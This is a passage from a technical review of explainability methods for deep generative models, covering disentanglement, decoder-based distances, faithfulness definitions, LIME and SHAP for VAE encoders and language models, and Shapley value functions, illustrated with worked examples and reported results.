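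Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, generative models built from invertible layers, on synthetic data that met these conditions. Flows trained without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data but did not recover the latent variables, while flows trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. The team also replaced the diagonal posterior in a VAE with a more flexible one, and a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes.

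Locatello and colleagues ruled out unsupervised disentanglement only in the absence of explicit assumptions, and they asked for such assumptions to be stated. Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is better described as an answer to that request. The theorem assumes that factors have orthogonal effects, and it is hard to know whether real factors do. For example, two gene programmes do not have orthogonal effects if they each raise some of the same genes and lower none.

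Partial guarantees are also possible. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) considers which latent variables influence which groups of observed variables, such as two sets of genes. It shows that the recovered variables influencing both sets cannot be functions of those that influence only one. An analyst could then separate shared from unshared influences without knowing what each variable measures.

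### Measuring distances through the decoder

*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) leaves the axes undetermined and identifies relationships between codes instead. It defines the distance between two codes as the length of the shortest curve joining them, measured in the data space after the curve is decoded. Rotating, twisting or stretching the latent space changes the curve's coordinates but not the decoded curve, so the distance stays the same. In the two-input example, the distance between the codes for (2, 1) and (0, 0) is always √5, about 2.24, while the straight-line distance in the latent space is 3.16 for the first three codes in the table and 14.4 for the stretched one.

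In theory, distances measured through the decoder should change less than straight-line distances when someone retrains a model. Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. The decoder distances did vary less, both on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. The theoretical guarantee requires a decoder that never maps two codes to the same output. The digit model had such a decoder, but the face model was an ordinary VAE and may not have met this condition, so the evidence for it is only experimental. To use these distances, an analyst must also choose how to measure distance between data points and run an optimisation to find each shortest curve.

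An analyst could apply the same idea to attribution by replacing the inner product of two codes with the inner product of their reconstructions, ⟨r(x), r(x′)⟩. In the two-input example, this gives scores of 4 and 1 in every row of the table. But these scores explain the reconstruction instead of the code, and they do not show what any single latent variable does.

### Separate maps do not mean separate factors

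Attribution maps might themselves help to choose the axes, if variables that track different factors depend on different parts of the image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, built a training method on this idea. They produce an attention map for each latent variable by computing its gradient at the encoder's last convolutional layer, averaging the gradient over each channel, and using those averages to weight the channels. They set negative values in the weighted sum to zero. To measure how far two maps A and B overlap, they use

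L = 2 Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / Σ (Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ)

which is 0 for maps that do not overlap and 1 for identical maps. They added this loss to FactorVAE, a VAE designed for disentanglement. The best disentanglement score on dSprites rose from about 0.82 to about 0.90, with a similar reconstruction error.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiment with 120 VAEs per dataset tested the relationship in the other direction, by raising β, the setting that controls the strength of disentanglement, from 1 to 5 and then to 10. If disentangled variables had separate maps, the overlap between maps should have fallen as β increased. The overlap rose on dSprites, as already described, and fell only slightly on MNIST, the handwritten digits (Spearman's ρ = −0.15).

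The two-input example shows how distinct factors can depend on the same pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the pixels at the right and left edges of a white bar. When the bar widens, both pixels brighten. When it moves to the right, the right pixel brightens and the left one dims. The original code, (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), therefore has one variable for width and one for position. Their scores are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have the same magnitude for each pixel and differ only in the sign of the left pixel's score. The maps of the rotated code do not overlap, but each of its variables depends on one edge and therefore mixes width with position.

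With negative scores set to zero, Liu and colleagues' formula gives an overlap of 0.8 for the code that separates width from position and 0 for the code that mixes them, so training to reduce overlap would wrongly favour the mixed code. Orthogonality can't identify the right code either, because in both codes the variables have perpendicular effects on the image. Under Simon and colleagues' theorem, the choice would depend on which pair of variables can take every combination of values.

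Liu and colleagues improved disentanglement, perhaps because their loss helps when factors occupy different regions. Their maps are also coarser than the pixel scores in this example. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, since they compare the best scores on one dataset, and Locatello and colleagues found that FactorVAE's scores vary widely between random seeds.

The test by Crabbé and van der Schaar also has a weakness, because it varies β without measuring how disentangled each VAE became. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relationship between regularisation strength and disentanglement. They also found that stronger regularisation generally made the encoder's means more correlated but the sampled codes less correlated. The saliency maps explain the means, so the higher correlation may be part of the reason the maps overlapped more on dSprites. The test is good evidence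 that raising β does not reliably separate the maps. The stronger claim, that even perfect disentanglement need not separate them, rests on the argument about shared pixels.

Liu and colleagues also used their maps to find anomalies, with the sum of all the elements of the encoder's mean vector as the target. That sum also depends on the choice of axes. In the two-input example it is 2x₁, so x₂ gets no credit, but after the rotation it is √2·x₁ + √2·x₂, so both inputs get credit. The maps still located anomalies such as cars and bicycles in video of a pedestrian walkway, with a score of up to 0.92 (where 1 is perfect), against 0.86 for comparing each frame with its reconstruction. Success at such a task does not establish that a map describes anything beyond one particular set of axes.

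### Four definitions of faithfulness

Faithfulness to a latent space could mean at least four things. These meanings can conflict, so a claim that an explanation is faithful is hard to assess until the intended meaning is specified.

One definition calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effect of changing inputs. This definition carries over directly from classifiers, and Crabbé and van der Schaar's deletion tests apply it to representations. It needs neither labels nor a decoder, but how far a representation moves depends on the scale of the latent axes. In the rotated code, deleting x₁ moves the representation by 2.83 and deleting x₂ moves it by 1.41. In the stretched code, the distances are 2.83 and 14.1, so a ranking that passes the test in one model fails in the other. The definition also doesn't cover generation, and deletion can produce off-distribution inputs.

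**Invariance under equivalent latent spaces.** We could require a faithful explanation to stay the same in every equivalent model. Syrota and colleagues formalize this requirement as an identifiable task, which is a computation on latent codes that gives the same result in all models with the same data distribution, once the codes are matched up. The requirement prevents an analyst from mistaking an accident of training for a fact about the data. However, an explanation can meet it and still be useless. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that equals 1 between any two different points. An attribution that gives every pixel the same score would also pass.

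Invariance can also be the wrong requirement. If a hospital's software feeds the third latent variable into a diagnosis, the hospital needs an explanation of that variable in that network. A rotated encoder computes a different function, so its explanation should differ. The scores (2, 1) and (2.83, 0) are each correct for their own encoder.

**Predicting the effect of changing latents on samples.** This is the closest of the four to what Treppner and colleagues wanted from a local explanation. In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022) vary one latent variable in a VAE, decode the results, and check by eye whether the encoder's attribution map for that variable fits the change. On handwritten digits, one variable controlled stroke thickness, and its map gave positive scores to the stroke and negative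 scores to the empty space around it. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, because an encoder can ignore a feature that the decoder changes.

Predictions about samples still depend on the axes. Increasing the second latent variable by one unit raises x₂ by 0.71 in the rotated model and by 0.07 in the stretched one. Expressing the latent change in standard deviations removes the difference in scale but not the effect of rotation. Such an explanation also does not show why the encoder gave a particular input its code.

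When users ask what a latent variable means, most probably hope the answer will match the true factors behind the data. We can test this only when we know those factors, which usually means using synthetic data. All six disentanglement measures that Locatello and colleagues studied require either many labels or access to the process that generated the data.

Under this definition, an explanation's score also depends on what the model has learned. Klein and colleagues trained a VAE on coloured digits in which the colour always matched the digit, and the VAE encoded the two together in a single latent variable. A faithful explanation of that variable would show the mixture, but it would be marked wrong when compared with the true factors.

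## LIME: local linear approximations of a generative model

LIME needs only a way to alter a model's input and a number to record from its output. An analyst can therefore apply it to an encoder or a text generator without access to the network's weights. The result depends heavily on which altered inputs the analyst tries and how the model behaves on them.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues first divide the input x into parts that people can recognise, such as words or image patches. A vector m of zeros and ones describes each altered copy, with mᵢ = 1 if the copy keeps part i and mᵢ = 0 if it does not. LIME chooses at random how many parts to keep and which ones, builds the corresponding text or image x′, and records the target g(x′). It gives each copy a weight

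π(x′) = exp(−D(x, x′)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the copy and the original, such as cosine distance for text, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then finds the constant w₀ and the coefficients wᵢ that minimise

Σ π(x′) · (g(x′) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ)²

where the outer sum runs over all the copies. The coefficients are the attribution scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows at most K of them to differ from zero. It picks the K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

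The weights can greatly change the scores. Suppose a prompt states a fact in two separate sentences. A language model gives the correct answer a log-probability of −1 if the prompt contains either sentence and −5 if it contains neither. If all four possible copies have equal weight, each sentence scores 2. If the original has weight 1, the copies missing one sentence have weight 0.5 and the copy missing both has weight 0.1, each sentence scores only 0.8. If LIME never removed both sentences, each would score 0. No linear function fits all four values, so the scores depend on how much weight each copy has. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the copies along with the explanation.

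### Applying it to an encoder

For the two-input encoder f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), LIME's scores do not depend on the sample weights, because the encoder is linear. At the input (2, 1), with zero standing in for a removed value, the first latent variable is 3 for the original, 2 without x₂, 1 without x₁ and 0 without either. LIME recovers the exact scores for this variable, 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Real encoders are nonlinear, so their scores vary with σ.

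LIME also works with the label-free target, the inner product of the original code and the altered one. For a fixed set of copies and weights, the least-squares coefficients are weighted sums of the recorded target values, so LIME is linear, as the label-free method requires. LIME is no longer linear when it limits the number of nonzero coefficients, because Lasso may select different parts for different latent variables. LIME also does not guarantee completeness. In the example of the repeated fact, removing both sentences lowers the target by 4, but their scores of 0.8 each add up to only 1.6.

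The table shows how each step changes.

| Step | Classifier | VAE encoder | Text generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the parts | Words or image patches | Patches, genes or groups of genes | Words, phrases, sentences or documents |
| Remove a part | Delete the word or grey out the patch | Grey or zero, though a zero count means a silent gene | Delete, mask or replace the text |
| Record the target | Class probability | One latent mean, or the inner product | Log-probability of the original text, or similarity of a new text to it |
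| Weight the copies | Distance between inputs | Distance between inputs, since latent distance depends on the axes | Often just the number of parts removed |
| Pay for each copy | One pass through the network | One pass | One pass for a fixed text, or a whole new generation |

Gene data make the first step harder because, with 20,000 genes and 5,000 copies, the linear model has more coefficients than data points. The analyst has to group the genes or use Lasso to discard most of them.

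### Applying it to a text generator

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, added LIME for text generators to Captum, a widely used explanation library. Their default target is the sum of the log-probabilities of the output tokens. They let users define the parts of the prompt to perturb, because removing single tokens often produces nonsense. One of their prompts describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, FL, and asks the model to continue with his interests. Changing only the token "Palm" would name a city that does not exist, so they treat the city as one part and replace it with Seattle. They also suggest grouping the city with the state so that both change together. A score's meaning also depends on the replacement. If "Sarah" replaces "Dave", the score measures the effect of switching between those two names, not how much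 the model relies on having a name at all.

Some versions drop the proximity weights. *TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite, a method for finding which parts of a context led to an answer, as LIME with the same weight for every copy. It also reports that LIME and ContextCite perform worse than the best methods at tracing outputs through long contexts.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues addressed the problems of text output and long input together in a framework called MExGen. They tested six mappings from an output to a number. One is the mean log-probability of the original output. It requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, since an altered prompt can make the original tokens very unlikely. The other five need only the new text that the model writes for each altered prompt:

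- Sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the new and original texts.
- BERT is BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of the two texts by their embeddings.
- BART is the log-probability that an auxiliary model would write the original text when given the new one.
- SUMM, adapted from the SHAP software library, does almost the same with a summarisation model.
- Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

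C-LIME, the framework's version of LIME, stays closer to the original input. It uses ten copies per part and removes at most three parts at once, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of copies and may remove any number of parts. C-LIME also gives the same total weight to each number of removed parts, and it scores every part instead of selecting K of them. The framework also includes L-SHAP, a local version of SHAP that measures the effect of removing one part while also removing up to two of its four nearest neighbours.

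To save queries, MExGen scores whole sentences first. For summaries, it then uses grammatical structure to split up to three of the highest-scoring sentences into phrases of at most about ten words. For question answering, it splits only the top sentence, into words. A 20-sentence article needs 200 copies for the first stage. If three sentences are then split into five phrases each, the second stage has 32 parts and needs 320 copies. However, a sentence containing two phrases with opposite effects may score near zero and never be split.

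Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring the change in the output. They used 100 news articles from each of two summarisation datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which gives all the tokens in a cluster the same score. The table shows the area under the curve of output change against the share of tokens removed, where higher is better.

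| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Removing one part at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, but by a wide margin only on DistilBart. There, removing one part of the text at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME, so the linear fit probably contributed little to the gain. Dividing the text sensibly and keeping the altered text close to the original seem to have mattered more. Captum's version of LIME did worse than C-LIME on DistilBart even when it used the same parts and at least as many queries.

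The ranking also depends on the mapping. The correlation between the BERT and SUMM rankings was 0.75 for DistilBart on XSUM and 0.83 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, while the log-probability rankings differed clearly from those of the text-based mappings. Log-probability rankings also performed well in tests that measured the output in other ways, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probability when it is available.

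In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, most preferred a different mapping. Between 55% and 60% thought BERT better explained how the model had produced a summary, while about 35% chose log-probability. The participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlighted text, so they could judge whether an explanation looked right but not whether it matched what the model computed. They rated C-LIME and PartitionSHAP about equally, although C-LIME did better in the removal tests.

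### Newer language models

The models in those tests are old. The largest, Flan-UL2, has 20 billion parameters, and all three process the prompt with a separate encoder, which most current chatbots lack. Work from 2026 covers newer models, and much of it is about how to avoid running the model hundreds of times for each explanation.

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, query a closed model once, then use a smaller open model to compute how probable the closed model's answer is under each altered prompt. LIME fits those values. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain answers from gpt-4o-mini and compared the results with gSMILE, a variant of LIME that queries gpt-4o-mini itself for new answers. On 50 questions in which they had labelled the five most influential words, their method scored 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, where a random ranking would score 0.5.

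This is weak evidence of faithfulness to gpt-4o-mini. The labels record which words people consider influential, and the method that did better never tested how gpt-4o-mini responds to a changed prompt. Its scores describe how the Qwen model evaluates an answer it did not write. They would also describe gpt-4o-mini if the two models relied on the same words, but checking that would require changing gpt-4o-mini's prompts.

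Other researchers amortise the cost, which means that they train an estimator once on many examples and then use it to explain new inputs cheaply. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, did this for models that write long chains of reasoning about an image. They divide the image into regions and define a region's effect as the drop in the log-probability of a reasoning step when the model cannot attend to that region. Measuring this directly for thousands of tokens is slow, so they predict it from attention weights, which the model computes anyway:

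score of region k = Σₕ wₕaₖₕ

Here aₖₕ is the average attention from head h to region k during the step, and wₕ is a learned weight. LIME fits a new linear model for each input, with one coefficient per part. This estimator has one coefficient per attention head and uses the same coefficients for every input. Kang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples, hiding 32 random combinations of regions in each, in about four and a half hours on one GPU.

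On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the estimator scored 0.72 for predicting the effects of hiding regions. A version of LRP adapted to attention scored 0.71, raw attention 0.40 and a random baseline 0.31. The estimator took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, against 2.6 seconds for LRP. Results were similar on a second model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Kang and colleagues credit AT2, a 2025 method, with using attention in the same way for text.

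The estimator is impressively fast, but holding the generated text fixed again hides some of the input's influence. Once a model has copied a number from a chart into its reasoning, hiding the chart barely affects later steps that use the number. Kang and colleagues also trained the estimator only on examples that ended in a correct answer, so the learned weights may be less accurate when the reasoning has gone wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

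*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an amortised method for explaining models that return only text, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One network learns to distinguish a model's real prompt–response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. Once trained, the second network explains a new response in a single pass without querying the language model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal, since a prompt sentence on the same topic as the response could score highly even if deleting it would not change the response.

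### Perturbations unlike the training data

LIME fits its explanation only to a model's outputs on altered copies of an input, and these copies are often off-distribution. Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and greying out patches produces images unlike any real photograph. Training does little to ensure that a model behaves sensibly on such inputs. If the model behaves differently on them than on real data, LIME's explanation will not describe its behaviour on real data.

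Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how badly this can mislead. They built a classifier that used only race to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and combined it with a harmless classifier that used a random, irrelevant feature. A third model, trained to recognise LIME's altered copies, sent those copies to the harmless classifier and real defendants to the racist one.

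The combined system agreed with the racist classifier on every real defendant in the test data, yet LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for all of them. For one defendant, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and that for the irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. A similar attack removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking for 84% of defendants. The attack on LIME worked well once the detector was reasonably accurate (an F1 score above about 0.8), which was easy to achieve because LIME added independent random noise to every feature.

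Slack and colleagues deliberately built their system to treat real inputs and altered copies differently, which ordinary models are not designed to do. But their experiment shows that an explanation can fit the altered copies perfectly and be wrong about every real input. The same problem could arise by accident in a generative model. If a VAE encoder was trained only on complete cells, its code for a profile with half the genes set to zero may reflect how unusual the input is more than which genes are missing. A chatbot may respond to a prompt with a sentence missing by asking for clarification, and a similarity target would then give that sentence a high score regardless of its content.

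### Realistic perturbations

A natural remedy is to have a generative model fill the gaps with plausible content, but the results so far are mixed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues filled in masked words with BERT, a language model trained for that task, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had more success with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the unmasked words and asked Claude to fill the gaps, preserving the classifier's label in half the copies and changing it in the other half. With only 20 copies per text, their method came closer than LIME to human judgements of which words mattered on all three datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.681, against 0.665 for Integrated Gradients. However, the comparison measures agreement with people, and Claude's predictions about which words would change the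 label influenced the copies. The method may therefore match human judgements better without being more faithful to the classifier.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, tested generative samplers against Slack and colleagues' attack. Samplers based on decision trees and on a network of Gaussian units made LIME much harder to fool on two of three datasets, but a VAE made it easier to fool. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect they chose the VAE's settings badly, which is plausible, but the result still shows that a generative sampler can be worse than crude noise if nobody checks its output.

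*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) uses a normalizing flow and a diffusion model to produce variations of a whole face to explain a hair-colour classifier. Every patch changes a little, so the method replaces LIME's zeros and ones with each patch's similarity to the original. On a measure of distance from the training data, real photographs scored 413, the flow's variations 398 and the diffusion model's 415. Faces with blacked-out patches scored 717, further from the training data than small photographs of animals and vehicles (640).

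The new explanations overlapped more with the hair in the pictures, but their faithfulness was harder to establish. In deletion tests, each method tended to do best when the test replaced pixels the same way the method did. Ademi and colleagues drew no firm conclusions from those tests. They also acknowledged that their method explains the classifier and the data distribution together. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and LIME would highlight both even if the classifier used only the hair.

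Kavak and Wachinger's results with plain Gaussian noise give another reason to doubt that realism is what helps. In 48 comparisons with a diffusion-based version of Integrated Gradients, a straight path from noise did significantly better in 40 and worse in none. Against a flow-based version, it did better in 23 and worse in five. Noise does not look like a photograph, so a reference image can score well on these tests without being realistic. Kavak and Wachinger did not test LIME or any VAE-based method, and they allow that generative models may still help when an explanation needs a meaningful alternative to the input. But anyone who adds a generator to LIME should compare it with a simple substitute, such as patches from randomly chosen real images.

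### When the model supplies its own perturbations

Treppner and colleagues hoped that a deep generative model's ability to produce new observations would make it easier to explain. Whether it does depends on how the model fills in values for removed genes. In the earlier example, an encoder uses gene A and ignores gene B, in cells where the two always rise and fall together. If the analyst sets removed genes to zero, LIME correctly attributes the encoder's output entirely to gene A.

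Suppose an accurate generator fills in whichever gene is missing. It can restore A from B and B from A, so the encoder's output changes only when both are missing. This is the same pattern as with the fact stated in two sentences, so LIME gives the genes equal scores. Those scores correctly show that both genes carry the information, but they no longer identify the one the encoder uses.

The explanation can change again if the VAE fills the gaps itself. A simple procedure is to put a placeholder in the gap, encode the cell, decode it and keep the decoded value. When A is missing, the encoder ignores B and infers the cell's state from the placeholder, so the decoder returns a value of A that matches the placeholder and contradicts B. The copy is off-distribution even though the VAE produced it, and all the credit goes back to A. The analyst could avoid the encoder by drawing many cells from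 the prior and keeping those that match the known genes. This would be slow, but it would divide the credit equally, giving a different explanation for the same VAE and target.

Gaps in what the VAE has learned also carry over into the explanation. If some real cells have a high A and a low B but the VAE never generates such cells, an analyst using only its samples could not discover that the encoder ignores B. A VAE also usually reconstructs its own samples well, which is a problem for targets such as reconstruction error. For a normal input, the error may hardly vary between copies, leaving LIME little to fit except noise.

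Replacing a deleted sentence with a language model's own best guess gives a low score to any sentence the model could have predicted, even if the model relied on that sentence when it was present. Using the model to judge its own output creates a similar risk. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained DistilBart with the SUMM mapping, DistilBart both wrote each new summary and supplied the probabilities used to compare it with the original, so any systematic error in DistilBart could affect both steps.

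An analyst can check for these effects by rerunning the explanation with the gaps filled from randomly chosen real examples or by a separately trained generator. If the scores change substantially, they depend on the sampler as well as the model being explained.

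## SHAP: sharing an output among inputs

LIME's scores depend on how much weight the analyst gives each altered copy, as with the prompt that states a fact in two sentences. SHAP removes this choice by using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The analyst still has to choose what to substitute for a missing feature, and with generative models that choice can change the explanation completely.

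### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be the expected target when the analyst knows only the features in the set S. This v is the value function. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the expected target when the analyst learns feature i after the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that feature i makes.

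For the two-sentence prompt, v is −5 when neither sentence is present and −1 otherwise. Whichever sentence comes first raises the target by 4 and the other then adds nothing, so each scores 2. The two scores add up to the full change of 4. SHAP scores always do this, because the changes along any one ordering add up to the difference between v with every feature present and v with none. SHAP therefore has the completeness that LIME lacks. It also gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes v. But these guarantees hold for whatever v the analyst chooses.

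### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

One way is to copy the missing values from a randomly chosen training example, whatever the known values are. These are independent draws:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The other way is to draw the missing values only from cases that match the known ones. These are conditional draws:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with two features that are always equal. Suppose both have mean zero, the target is f = x₁ and the input is (1, 1).

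| Known features | v with independent draws | v with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, learning x₁ raises v by 1 whether it comes first or second, and learning x₂ never changes v, so the scores are (1, 0). With conditional draws, learning either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first raises v by 1 and the second adds nothing. The scores are therefore (½, ½).

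The scores (1, 0) describe the network's computation, which uses x₁ but not x₂, while (½, ½) describes the data, in which either feature is enough to predict the output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues (2022) found a similar case in real data. In *Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space*, they trained a conditional VAE on records of 1,310 Titanic passengers and applied SHAP to its two latent coordinates, replacing each missing feature with its average. One cluster consisted entirely of men, yet sex had a low score and title a high one. They concluded that the model used only title to separate the points. A title such as "Mr" reveals a passenger's sex, so conditional draws would probably have given sex a substantial share. The VAE also received a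 separate classifier's predictions of who survived, so that classifier influenced the latent coordinates.

Janzing and colleagues argue that only independent draws explain a model. They distinguish a property of a real object from the number entered into the algorithm. An analyst can change the number without changing the object, so the number's effect on the output doesn't depend on how properties influence each other in the world. If they are right, assuming independent features, as Lundberg and Lee did for convenience, explains a model better than using the conditional draws in their definition of SHAP.

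Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, favour conditional draws. Independent draws can produce impossible inputs, such as a husband who has never married, an example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). They can also hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income, then fine-tuned it to stop depending on the input for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but with independent draws its score for sex fell to zero. With conditional draws, the two networks had similar scores. The zero correctly shows that the new network doesn't use the input for sex, but it would mislead an auditor, because the network could still infer sex from other features.

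Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they explained a linear model of loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked using independent draws. This was almost certain in advance, because for a linear model the independent-draw score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the output falls when feature i is set to its average. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes the model had left out.

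### Why generative models make the choice harder

Considering only the network's computation is reasonable when explaining a loan decision, but harder to justify for a generative model, whose purpose is to learn how features depend on each other. scVI can summarise thousands of genes in a few dozen latent variables only because many genes rise and fall together, and these dependencies make the two sets of scores differ. An analyst who wants to know both which genes the encoder uses and which genes carry the information has to compute both sets.

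The problem largely disappears when the analyst explains the decoder using latent variables as features. A VAE's standard-normal prior makes the latent variables independent, so independent and conditional draws from it have the same distribution. The codes of real data may still be correlated, and the scores then depend on whether the analyst draws from the prior or from those codes.

### Using the model's own distribution

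Conditional draws require a distribution that is hard to estimate for thousands of features. A deep generative model has already learned a joint distribution, so the draws can come from the model being explained. This makes the explanation circular, because the model's errors about the data also affect how much credit each feature gets.

Suppose the target is again x₁ and the input is (1, 1), but the features are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given only x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is ρ, so the conditional scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. If the true correlation is 0.4, the scores should be (0.8, 0.2). If the model has wrongly learned a correlation of 0.9, the scores computed from its own samples are (0.55, 0.45), and these scores alone don't show that the correlation is wrong.

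The scores (0.55, 0.45) correctly show how informative each feature is under the distribution the model learned, but they are wrong as a finding about the data. Frye and colleagues train a separate generative model to supply the missing features, which avoids sharing the explained model's errors but may introduce others.

Circularity is harmless when the target is a property of the model's distribution. To explain log p(x), an analyst can set v(S) = log p(x_S), the log-probability that the model gives to the known features alone, without sampling the missing ones. By the chain rule, each feature's contribution in a given ordering is its log-probability given the features before it, and the scores add up to log p(x). If two yes-or-no features are always equal and each value is equally likely, log p(x) is −0.69 and each feature scores −0.35. A typical VAE decoder treats the features as independent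 given the latent code, so an analyst can compute p(x_S) by leaving out the missing features and averaging over codes, though that average can be hard to estimate accurately.

### Reconstruction error

Takeishi's scores for reconstruction error, described earlier, use the model being explained, a probabilistic version of principal component analysis (PCA), to fill in missing measurements. The value function is the resulting expected reconstruction error, with no classifier involved. Because the model is Gaussian, Takeishi could calculate each expectation exactly, which is not generally possible for a deep VAE. He rejected independent draws because detecting anomalies by reconstruction error usually works only when the features depend on each other.

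Conditional draws do not always identify which input is at fault. For example, a model may expect two measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, to be equal, and reconstruct both as their average. The error is then (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which is 4.5 for the record (3, 0). When the model fills in a missing measurement, it copies the known one, so the error stays at zero until both are known, and each measurement scores 2.25. These equal scores show only that the measurements disagree. Independent draws give scores of 4.5 and 0, which attribute the error to the measurement further from its mean.

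With more measurements, the normal ones can show which are faulty. Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 related features and made five of them disagree with the rest in each outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores. With independent draws, a quarter of explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional draws produced wrong explanations far less often. The independent draws combined values from different records and so created new outliers, which meant that the value function measured the effects of the procedure as well as those of the faulty features. This problem is relevant to autoencoders too, although the detector in the study was not one. The conditional draws came from the known distribution behind the synthetic data, and analysts rarely know the distribution behind their own data.

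In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg and colleagues also worked without a classifier, but they explained a different target, the reconstructed value of each feature with the largest errors. In their example, a prescription lists far more painkillers than the autoencoder reconstructs. The patient's youth, lack of other illnesses and recent previous prescription pushed the reconstructed amount down, while a recent car accident pushed it up. This explanation helps an investigator more than a list of large errors would.

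They tested the method on 5,000 artificial anomalies, using hand-built autoencoders so that the correct features were known. It missed a feature in only seven cases. All seven were fixed by using a larger background set, which is the sample of records that supplies missing values. The test was easy because the networks only added and subtracted inputs.

On credit card data, Antwarg and colleagues replaced the features that explained an anomaly with their average values. The mean error fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with SHAP's features, to 0.0189 with LIME's and to 0.0181 with randomly chosen ones. Replacing random features thus produced about nine-tenths of the reduction seen with SHAP's. On network-intrusion data, the same replacement raised the error, from 0.0005 to 0.0006 with SHAP's features and to 0.0017 with random ones.

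### Genes and latent variables

Withnell, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *XOmiVAE*, attached a classifier to a VAE that compresses the activity of 58,043 genes into 128 latent variables. They trained and tested the model on a total of 9,081 tissue samples covering 33 tumour types. The target for the main results was the classifier's score for a tumour type before conversion to a probability. They used Deep SHAP to divide that score among the genes and, separately, among the latent variables. Deep SHAP approximates SHAP values by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on reference samples and passing the differences back through the network.

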